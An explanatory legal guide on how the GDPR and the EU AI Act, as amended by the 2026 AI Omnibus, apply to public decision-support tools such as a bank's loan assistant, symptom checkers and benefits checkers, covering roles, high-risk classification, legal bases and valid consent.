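# Transparency and human oversight of public AI tools under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

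## The two laws, whom they bind and when they apply

Two European Union laws govern decision-support tools, meaning software that gives a person information, a recommendation or a score to use in making a decision. Members of the public use such tools to decide, for example, whether to see a doctor, which loan to take or whether they qualify for a benefit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, governs AI systems.

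The GDPR gives people the right to know who uses their data and why, and it restricts decisions made by machines alone. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which are subject to its strictest rules, so that a competent person can understand, question, override or stop them.

A loan assistant on a bank's website that answers questions, suggests loans and accepts or refuses applications falls under both laws. The GDPR applies because the assistant handles applicants' incomes and debts, and the AI Act applies because it runs on AI. Compliance with one law is no defence under the other. If a lender instead scores applicants with a fixed formula written by its own staff, the GDPR applies but the AI Act does not. Few public AI tools fall under the AI Act alone, because handling an account name, or often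 an IP address, is enough for the GDPR to apply.

### Personal data and the six legal bases

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. "Processing" covers nearly everything an organisation can do with such data, from collecting it to deleting it, whether a neural network or a clerk does the work. Whoever is responsible must have a specific purpose, use no more data than that purpose needs, keep the data secure and be able to prove all this to a regulator. Article 9 gives stricter protection to special category data, which covers health (nearly all the data a symptom checker handles), political opinions, religion and a few other matters.

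Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. Article 6 offers six:

- consent, where the person has agreed to the use of their data for a specific purpose;
- contract, where the organisation needs the data to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps the person requested before signing one;
- legal obligation, where EU or national law requires the processing;
- vital interests, where somebody's life or physical safety depends on it;
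- public task, where a body needs the data for official duties or other work in the public interest that the law assigns to it;
- legitimate interests, where the organisation or a third party has a real need that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh (public authorities cannot use this one for their official tasks).

Consent has no priority over the GDPR's other five legal bases for processing personal data, though people new to the subject often assume it is the default. A bank assessing a loan application will usually consider contract or legal obligation first.

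### AI systems sorted by risk

The AI Act works more like product-safety law. A company's duties depend mainly on a system's purpose, and much less on whose data it processes. The first recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restates the Act's aims as improving the single market, encouraging trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

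Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices, including AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful choices. The Act permits high-risk systems but sets requirements for data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Article 50 adds transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other machine-generated content, regardless of risk class. The Act imposes hardly any duties for most other software. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

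A single tool can fall under several of these headings. The loan assistant comes under Article 50 because it is a chatbot. It is also on the Act's high-risk list, subject to a test with its own exceptions, because it assesses whether individuals are creditworthy.

### Controllers, processors, providers and deployers

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed, and it has most of the duties. A processor, such as a hosting company, handles data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

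The AI Act uses its own terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who asks the loan assistant about mortgages for personal reasons is therefore not a deployer, but is very likely a data subject under the GDPR.

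If the bank rents its assistant from a software company that sells it under the company's own brand, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank is also the controller because it decides why applicants' data go into the tool, and the software company, which hosts the tool on the bank's instructions, is a processor.

Small changes in the facts can change a company's role. If the bank commissions the tool and launches it under its own name, it becomes provider, deployer and controller. If the software company keeps the customers' chats to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that training and needs a legal basis for it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a bank that puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. Contracts can allocate some of the work, but a company cannot avoid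 a role by calling itself something else.

Both laws can apply to organisations outside the EU. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act covers foreign businesses if they place AI on the EU market or if people use its outputs in the EU. The GDPR covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

### What applies in December 2026

Under the original AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus), postponed them a few days before that date. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March. The two reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Regulation is dated 8 July and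 entered into force on 27 July.

Legislators gave their reasons in recital 2: technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that were to supervise and certify systems. The standards are voluntary, but a system that follows them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Without them, a provider has to decide for itself what, for example, adequate accuracy means for a credit model, and the regulator may disagree.

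| Rules | Apply from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | Binding |
| AI Act: original bans (Article 5) and AI literacy duty | 2 February 2025 | Binding; the AI Omnibus softened the literacy duty |
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Binding |
| AI Act: transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Binding |
| Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Binding; the grace period has just ended |
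| New bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Binding |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, systems built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The grace period for marking never extended to the other transparency duties, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, a chatbot launched in 2024 has had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, just as a new one must.

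Because of the postponement, the AI Act does not oblige the bank to have anyone oversee the loan assistant until 2 December 2027. Until then, of the two laws, only the GDPR can require the bank to involve a person, through its rules on automated decisions.

The gap may last longer for tools already in use. High-risk systems lawfully on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Cooley reads the rule as applying by type and model, so once one unit is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling units of the same design. It is hard to say how much this protects a bank, because companies often revise AI products and a significant redesign after the deadline triggers all the duties.

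Cooley's overview lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. This could mislead readers, because Article 111 of the original Act already set that date, and only for systems in use before the high-risk rules begin. A benefits office that buys a new eligibility tool in 2028 should not assume it has until 2030 to comply.

Besides moving dates, the AI Omnibus changed the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Cooley describes the change as a shift of responsibility towards the Commission and the member states, which are now to support companies in developing this knowledge. Companies still have a weaker duty. According to Recital 8 of the European Union's Regulation, they must take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems.

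A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use special category data to detect and correct bias, including in systems outside the high-risk class. A bank could use it to check whether its assistant refuses one ethnic group more often than others. According to AKOS, the processing must be strictly necessary, and anonymised or synthetic data must be insufficient. The Commission had also wanted to exempt providers from registering a system in the EU database when they themselves judged that an exception took it out of the high-risk class. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

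The AI Office, part of the Commission, also gained exclusive power to supervise systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. Financial institutions are among the exceptions, so a national supervisor would ordinarily oversee the loan assistant.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes in the text of the Act, with additions in green and deletions in red.

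### Which texts bind and which only guide

The GDPR, the AI Act and the AI Omnibus are all EU regulations, so they bind companies, authorities and courts in every member state directly, without needing a national law to implement them. The binding rules are in the numbered articles. The recitals, the paragraphs of reasoning that come before the articles, create no obligations by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, as the unofficial guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

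The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is the final authority on what the articles mean. A national court that is unsure of a provision can refer a question to the CJEU. The answer guides courts and authorities throughout the Union and normally applies as if the provision had always had that meaning. A ruling on a case from one country can therefore affect companies across the EU. After the CJEU decided a case about a German credit-scoring agency in December 2023, for example, lenders across the EU had to reconsider which of their scores counted as automated decisions.

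Guidelines rank below the laws themselves. The Commission issues guidelines on the AI Act, including its 2026 guidance on the transparency duties (the Article 50 Guidelines). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities agree common positions, issues guidelines on the GDPR. Guidelines create no new duties, and a court may reject the interpretation of the law in them. But regulators tend to follow them, so a company that departs from them should be prepared to justify its position.

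A proposal has no legal force, however likely its adoption. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, but the law still required high-risk systems to comply by 2 August 2026 until the postponement took effect six days before that deadline. A company that stopped preparing in the spring would have been relying on a change that might not have been adopted in time.

### The unfinished reform of the GDPR

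Changes to the GDPR are still only a proposal. The Commission presented them on 19 November 2025 in a larger bill that also covers cookies, data sharing and the reporting of security incidents. Journalists call both this bill and the AI Omnibus the "Digital Omnibus", so readers may wrongly think the GDPR has already changed. According to the European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the bill would, among other things, make it easier to use personal data for AI training and narrow the definition of personal data.

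Parliament decides on the bill "on an equal footing with the Council", according to its legislative record, so both must approve it. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council's version keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission wanted to change. The member states had resisted that change since February, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

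Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Members presented a first draft report on 13 July, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. The draft would strengthen privacy protections and withdraw some of the relief for companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*.

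Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the bill. The Austrian campaign group noyb graded them in its *Ranking* (2026). By its count, the centre-right European People's Party pushed hardest to loosen the rules, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly sought to tighten them. The grades reflect noyb's own view of what privacy requires, but *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) also found the camps in Parliament far apart in early October.

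Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The two sides can start negotiating only then, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) confirms. The AI Omnibus took four months to go from Parliament's position to entry into force, under a tight deadline. At that pace, the GDPR changes would become law around the middle of 2027. A later date seems more likely, because the GDPR bill is broader and more contested than the AI Omnibus and has no comparable deadline.

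## Working out which duties a tool triggers

Anyone who wants to know what the two laws require of a particular tool can ask six questions in order:

1. Is it an AI system? If not, the AI Act does not apply.
2. Does it process personal data, and who is the controller? If it does, the controller has to comply with the GDPR.
3. Who is the provider, and who is the deployer? The AI Act gives them different duties.
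4. Does it interact directly with people? If so, the provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless an exception applies.
5. Is it high-risk? The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems in this class.
6. Does it decide something, or only advise? The GDPR restricts some decisions that machines make alone.

The fifth question takes by far the most work.

### Software, data and roles

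Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to websites that match voters with parties. A site is an AI system if it infers the best match from patterns in its data, but not if it uses a static questionnaire and fixed scoring, and a voter may be unable to tell which kind they are using.

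The answer to the second question is nearly always yes. A benefits calculator could fall almost entirely outside the GDPR only if it ran entirely in the visitor's browser and sent nothing back to its publisher.

On the third question, a deployer is whoever has authority over a system's use, but the Act does not define authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Article 50 Guidelines, explain that a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, and does not need technical control over it. A bank that rents a chatbot is therefore a deployer even if it cannot change the code. Employees who follow the bank's instructions are not separate deployers.

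A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. Suppose an employer takes a general chatbot that is not high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, so the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

The fourth question is only whether the tool interacts directly with people. A website chatbot or a telephone voice agent does, but a scoring model in a bank's back office does not, although it may matter far more to the applicant.

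### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is that the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from education to border control. Only the second has an exemption for minor tasks.

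The Commission was due to publish guidelines on this test by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). It released a draft on 19 May, and consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final examples may differ, so a provider should check for the final text before relying on the draft's examples. Neither version is binding, which is also true of the Commission's other guidelines.

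Both routes depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. For general-purpose systems, the European Commission also counts high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. That reading is open to challenge, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and a provider in this position has not specified one.

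Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot also exempt them. A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk even though an official makes the decision. So is a system that only flags benefit claims for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or stop a payment.

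### The Annex III entries that reach the public

Annex III is exhaustive, so a use it does not list is not high-risk by this route, however much harm it might do. Six entries matter most to the public. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Annex III entry | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits and services, point 5(a) | Judging for a public authority who qualifies for unemployment benefit or social housing, or whose application is more urgent | Working out which office should handle an application |
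| Creditworthiness, point 5(b) | Scoring people who apply for a loan or mortgage | Detecting financial fraud; valuing collateral |
| Life and health insurance, point 5(c) | Assessing an applicant's risk or setting the premium | Car and home insurance; checking claims |
| Emergencies, point 5(d) | Ranking emergency calls; deciding which emergency patients come first | Transcribing calls; booking medical appointments |
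| Education, point 3 | Assessing applicants for admission; marking work that counts towards a final grade | Language apps that people use by choice; answering questions about admission requirements |
| Recruitment, point 4(a) | Targeting job advertisements; filtering applications; ranking candidates | Helping candidates to improve their own CVs |

The benefits entry covers only systems for use by public authorities or on their behalf. A company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated a task to it or asked for its support in specific cases. A charity that offers a benefits checker on its own initiative is not acting on an authority's behalf, so the entry does not cover its checker.

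The credit entry protects access to what the Act calls essential services. The European Commission interprets these as including ordinary loans, mortgages, housing, electricity and telephone contracts, but not travel loans or premium credit cards. A system used for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk. A provider that claims to serve only non-essential ones has to be able to prove it to the authority. The entry covers software that assesses the borrower and sets the interest rate in one process, but not software that only sets rates.

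The credit entry protects natural persons, and the Commission counts self-employed people among them. But the Commission excludes systems that score the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. This distinction will be hard to apply to sole traders, who often don't separate their personal and business finances.

Unlike the credit entry, the insurance entry has no exception for fraud detection. It extends to long-term care insurance, some personal pensions and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. A bank therefore has to check both entries if its software assesses customers for credit life insurance when they take out a mortgage.

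In education and recruitment, whether a tool is high-risk depends largely on who receives its output. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not high-risk if the jobseeker runs it and nobody else sees the results. Similar software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to match jobseekers with vacancies. A platform that recommends degree courses to school-leavers is not high-risk either, but it would be if it helped a university decide which of them to admit.

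The distinction makes sense if the main danger is an institution's power over an individual. But it leaves many of the tools people use to make their own decisions outside the strictest rules, even though bad advice can do as much harm as a bad decision by an institution. If an app wrongly shows a course as out of reach, a school-leaver may never apply. The Commission accepts that a job-search tool may indirectly affect a candidate's chances, but still excludes it from those rules.

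### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if its purpose is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group;
- improving the result of finished human work, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher who suddenly marks more harshly, provided that the system does not replace or influence the earlier judgement without proper human review;
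- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating an application before an official reads it.

Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and it insists that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

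The exemption covers a chatbot that looks up facts in an applicant's file for a benefits official, such as the applicant's age. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers shape the decision even though the official remains responsible for it. Likewise, exempt software may sort documents into folders by type, but may not label them "useful" or "less useful".

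A provider also cannot avoid duties by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If the parts together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission classifies them as one system.

A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, but sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. The Commission even counts software that assigns children to schools by home address, siblings and available places. Since judging individuals nearly always involves profiling them, the exemption mostly helps tools that do clerical work, such as translation or scheduling.

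The profiling rule makes a system high-risk only if the system is already on the Annex III list. A vacancy finder for jobseekers profiles them by evaluating their skills and preferences, but it is not high-risk because no Annex III entry covers it.

The provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies, without needing an authority's approval in advance. It must put the assessment in writing before launch and register the system in the EU database. According to the Commission, the document should describe the system's purpose and name the Annex III entry that covers it. It should also explain which of the four conditions applies and why the system does no profiling. A market surveillance authority can ask for this document at any time. If it disagrees with the assessment, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a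 system to avoid them.

### The separate route for medical-device software

Symptom checkers are usually classed as high-risk through Annex I, which lists the EU's two medical device regulations (Osborne Clarke, *Life Sciences and Healthcare*). To qualify by this route, the AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and it must be subject to assessment by an outside body (EU Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG, 2025).

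Whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose. An app that tells people their symptoms suggest appendicitis has a medical purpose, while one that gives general tips on healthy eating usually does not. Whether a device needs outside assessment depends on its risk class, and under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to a class that needs it. Most symptom checkers should therefore be high-risk.

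The European Commission confirms that it makes no difference if the users are consumers or the software runs remotely. The Article 6(3) exemption is not available on this route, so a provider cannot rely on the argument that its symptom checker only does preparatory work for a doctor.

A provider could not avoid the high-risk duties in an emergency setting by designing a tool that makes no clinical assessment. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that sorts people who contact a mental health crisis service by urgency. The chatbot is high-risk even if it is not a medical device, because the emergencies entry in Annex III covers it. Its provider would have to comply eight months sooner than the provider of a medical device, because the Annex III duties start first.

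### The loan assistant's three functions

Suppose a bank commissions the loan assistant and runs it under its own name, so the bank is provider, deployer and controller. Customers type questions into a chat window, receive suggestions for loans and can apply on the spot. The assistant scores each application and accepts or refuses it without involving an employee. Article 50 covers the assistant as a whole, but the high-risk test gives different results for its three functions.

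**Answering questions** is not high-risk. The European Commission excludes from the credit entry customer support that explains the terms on an application form. It also excludes support that tells customers how a particular answer might affect their chances of approval, provided the support plays no part in the bank's own assessment.

**Suggesting loans** is not high-risk either, as long as the assistant only looks for a suitable product or makes a personalised offer. This involves profiling customers, but no Annex III entry covers the activity. It becomes high-risk if the assistant offers customers only the loans it predicts they can repay, because it is then assessing their creditworthiness, whatever the bank calls the feature.

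**Accepting or refusing applications** is high-risk. The credit entry covers it because the assistant evaluates whether a person can and will repay, and the exemption is unavailable because the assistant does this by profiling. This function is also the most likely to produce an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR.

Whether the bank can keep the three results apart depends on how it builds the assistant. If the chat and the suggestions are separable and feed nothing into the score, only the scoring system is high-risk. But if a customer mentions in the chat that they have just lost their job, and the assistant uses this to score their application, the chat influences the decision and the Commission would classify the combined system as high-risk. A bank that wants to limit its duties therefore has a reason to keep the chat away from the credit model, even if the extra information would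 make the score more accurate.

### Five other tools

The table applies the same six questions to five tools that the public might use. The assumptions are that a company offers the symptom checker, the legal chatbot and the general chatbot directly to consumers, a public authority runs the benefits checker, and a newspaper publishes the voting-advice tool.

| Tool | AI system? | Personal data and controller | Provider and deployer | Direct interaction? | High-risk? | Decides or advises? |
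|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker | Yes, if it infers | Health data; the company | Company is provider; perhaps no deployer | Yes | Usually, as a medical device | Advises |
| Benefits-eligibility checker | Not if it only applies fixed rules | Income, family, often health; the authority | Authority is deployer, and provider if it launches the tool under its own name | Yes | Probably | Advises, unless the authority acts on the result automatically |
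| Legal-advice chatbot | Yes | Details of disputes, often sensitive; the company | Company is provider; perhaps no deployer | Yes | No | Advises |
| Voting-advice tool | Not if the scoring is fixed | Political opinions; the newspaper | Newspaper is deployer, and provider if it launches the tool under its own name | Yes | Yes, in the Commission's draft | Advises |
| General chatbot | Yes | Whatever users type; the company | Company is provider; perhaps no deployer | Yes | Depends on how the company presents and limits it | Advises |

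The benefits checker is probably high-risk, but the European Commission's examples leave some doubt. The Commission treats systems as high-risk even if they only evaluate eligibility and leave the award to somebody else. That would seem to cover an authority's online checker, even if its result is only an estimate. But the Commission excludes software that tells loan applicants how their answers may affect their chances, and an online benefits check does much the same for claimants. It is safer for an authority to assume that the checker is high-risk.

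The legal chatbot is outside the high-risk list because point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems that help courts and certain dispute-resolution bodies, not the parties or their lawyers. Someone facing eviction who relies on a chatbot's account of the law therefore gets none of the high-risk protections that would apply if a judge used similar software to interpret the case.

The voting-advice tool is the most debatable of the five. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The Commission says a system must aim at such influence, not merely be capable of it, but it includes tools that recommend the closest party because a recommendation can steer voters. The publisher of a neutral tool could reply that it aims to inform voters and has no interest in whom they choose. If the Commission's view prevails, the exemption is unlikely to help, because matching someone's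 political views with a party's looks like profiling.

A user can ask a general chatbot everything that the other four tools answer, but its classification does not change with each question. The classification depends on how the company describes the chatbot and what limits it sets. For elections, the Commission is satisfied if the chatbot refuses to give voting advice or keeps to neutral facts, such as where and when to vote. The Commission gives no equally specific guidance for questions about benefits or symptoms.

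### When nobody is the deployer

A self-employed plumber who asks a general chatbot about a business loan is a deployer, but not when asking about a family mortgage, because that use is purely personal. This exception spares private individuals from rules written for organisations, but it can leave nobody to perform some duties.

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. When an Annex III system helps to make decisions about people, deployers must also tell those people that it is being used, and may have to explain its role in the decision. These duties don't bind someone who consults a symptom checker at home. There, the only person who can question the tool's advice is the user, who is worried, probably has no medical training and came to the tool for guidance.

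Article 50 has a similar gap. Its duty to tell people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them falls on the deployer. If someone runs such a system during a video call to decide whether to trust a new partner, the AI Act does not require them to tell the other person.

One way to narrow the gap would be to treat the company behind a consumer app as both its provider and its deployer. The European Commission accepts that one organisation can hold both roles. The argument has some force for a symptom checker, because the company chooses the app's single purpose and keeps it running. It is weaker for a general chatbot, because the user decides what to use it for and how. The difficulty does not arise when another organisation offers the company's tool to the public. A hospital that puts a symptom checker on its website is a deployer, as is the bank with its loan assistant.

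The provider's duties remain in every case. It must respect the bans in Article 5 and, unless an exception applies, tell people that they are dealing with AI, whoever they are and whatever they use the tool for. If the system is high-risk, the provider must also make it accurate, supply clear instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor its performance after launch. Good design can partly make up for the lack of a deployer, for example by showing users how uncertain an answer is and when to call a doctor instead.

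The GDPR also protects people who use the symptom checker at home. Its exemption for individuals' private use of personal data does not cover the companies that provide the tools. The company behind the checker still needs a legal basis, must meet the stricter conditions for health data and must tell users what happens to their answers. The provider's high-risk duties under the AI Act will not apply until 2 August 2028. Until then, home users rely on these GDPR rules, the AI Act's transparency duties and bans, and medical-device law.

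## Consent, other legal bases and the privacy notice

The bank can use a single message to the loan assistant for several purposes. It uses the message to answer the customer's question and then stores it. Later, it may use the message to train a new version of the model or to choose which advertisements the customer sees. Each use needs its own legal basis, which the bank has to choose before that use begins.

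An EDPB taskforce divided ChatGPT's data processing in much the same way, according to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB Regulatory Insights from Taskforce Report*. It separated collecting training data, preparing it and training the model from handling users' prompts and answers, and from training on those prompts.

### A legal basis for each use

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that a company can rely on contract as a legal basis only if the processing is objectively indispensable to something the contract promises the customer. Processing does not qualify merely because it is useful to the company or mentioned in the contract.

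Legitimate interests is more flexible, but it takes more work. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), final since 10 November, set three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. There must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. The person's interests and rights must not override it. The company should assess all three before it starts processing the data and keep a record, and it must tell people which interest it is pursuing. The EDPB warns companies against choosing this basis just because it looks less demanding than the others, though it does not treat it as a last resort.

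For the loan assistant, the three bases work out roughly like this:

| Use | Consent | Contract | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | Poor fit, because a customer who withdraws it loses the service | Fits customers with an account or an application in progress | Fits general questions from visitors |
| Keeping the conversation | Fits an optional chat history | Fits if the history is part of the service | Fits storage for a limited time, for complaints or security |
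| Improving the model | Fits if refusing costs the customer nothing | Fails, because the assistant can answer without it | Possible, with safeguards and an easy way to object |
| Advertising | Needed for advertising based on chats | Fails | Possible for some general marketing of the bank's own products |

Improving the model is the hardest case. Wanting a better product meets the first condition, because a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) reports that the CJEU confirmed this in a case about the Dutch tennis association. For the second condition, the bank has to ask whether invented conversations, or real ones without names and account numbers, would train the model just as well. The third condition is the most difficult, because people who describe their debts to a bank expect it to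 use the information for their loan, and many would be surprised to learn that it was also used to train a model. The bank can strengthen its case by removing identifying details, leaving out children's chats and letting customers opt out before training begins.

LinkedIn had to make similar changes. In March 2025 it told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data on the basis of legitimate interests. After the regulator intervened, LinkedIn narrowed the plan, explained it better, added safeguards for minors and offered an opt-out, according to LexisNexis (2025). The regulator gave no formal approval and said it would keep monitoring the company.

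The case for requiring consent is clearer for advertising based on chats. In the Meta ruling, the CJEU found that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data without their consent. Someone who has told a bank's chatbot about missed payments has even less reason to expect advertising based on that chat. A bank may be able to rely on legitimate interests to promote its own products, but it must stop as soon as the customer objects. Marketing by email usually needs consent under separate ePrivacy rules, with an exception for some existing customers.

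The bank can't ask for consent and then switch to legitimate interests when the customer refuses, because it would have offered a choice that did not exist. If it collects chats to answer questions and decides a year later to train on them, Article 6(4) requires it to check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless it has the customer's consent or a specific law allows the new use. It must also inform customers before the training starts.

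### What makes consent valid

Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that it obtained consent, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse without being disadvantaged. Article 7(4) is aimed at companies that make a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. If customers must agree to model training before they can use the loan assistant, their consent is probably invalid. The EDPB rejects the argument that customers are free to use another bank's chatbot, according to Manatt's *EDPB Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR*. Otherwise, the validity of consent would depend on what competitors offered.

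An imbalance of power can also undermine consent. A claimant who needs housing benefit cannot freely refuse the benefits office, so public authorities can seldom rely on consent. The problem is milder for a bank, but customers who are asked halfway through a loan application to let the bank train AI on their chats may fear that refusing will hurt their chances. It would be better to ask at another time and to state plainly that the answer does not affect the loan.

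Consent is specific if people can agree to one purpose and refuse another. A single button for "improving our services and showing you relevant offers" combines two of the uses in the table, so the bank should ask about them separately.

Chatbot providers often treat accepting the terms of service, or continuing past a line such as "by continuing to chat, you agree", as consent, but neither is valid. A person who accepts terms is agreeing to a contract, and Article 7(2) requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020), the EDPB considers consent invalid if people give it by accepting a general privacy policy or through a pre-ticked box for general terms. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Updates Guidelines on GDPR Consent* reports that the EDPB also doesn't accept merely continuing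 to use a website as a sign of agreement. People keep typing because they want an answer, so their next message isn't evidence that they want to help train a model.

A valid consent request for the loan assistant could be very short. The bank might ask, "May we use your chats to improve this assistant?", with "Yes" and "No" buttons of equal size and a note that the assistant works the same either way. The bank would keep a record of the wording, the date and the answer. If customers can agree with one click, they should be able to withdraw consent about as quickly.

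If a customer withdraws consent, the training the bank has already done remains lawful, but the bank has to stop using the customer's chats and, if the customer asks, delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out, in discussing the right to object, that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. The same problem arises when someone withdraws consent. A company that takes withdrawal seriously would therefore leave some time between collecting chats and training on them.

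Article 8 sets an age limit for consent to online services offered directly to children. The default is 16, but member states may set it as low as 13. Germany has kept 16, France has chosen 15, Italy 14 and Belgium 13. Below the limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. The limit applies only where consent is the legal basis. A company that relies instead on legitimate interests must give children's interests particular weight when balancing them against its own.

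### Health and other sensitive data

Processing special category data requires both a legal basis and one of the exceptions in Article 9. Contract and legitimate interests are not among those exceptions. Some exceptions are narrow, such as the one for healthcare by professionals bound to secrecy, and others depend on a specific law. A company that offers a symptom checker directly to consumers will therefore usually need explicit consent.

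Ordinary consent can take the form of a clear action, but explicit consent needs an express statement. Ticking an empty box beside "I agree that this app may use my symptoms to suggest possible causes" is enough, whereas deliberately describing a rash is not. The symptom checker's provider may require this consent, because the tool cannot work without health data, but may not also require consent to use the symptoms for advertising. Explicit consent to an automated decision is a separate question under Article 22.

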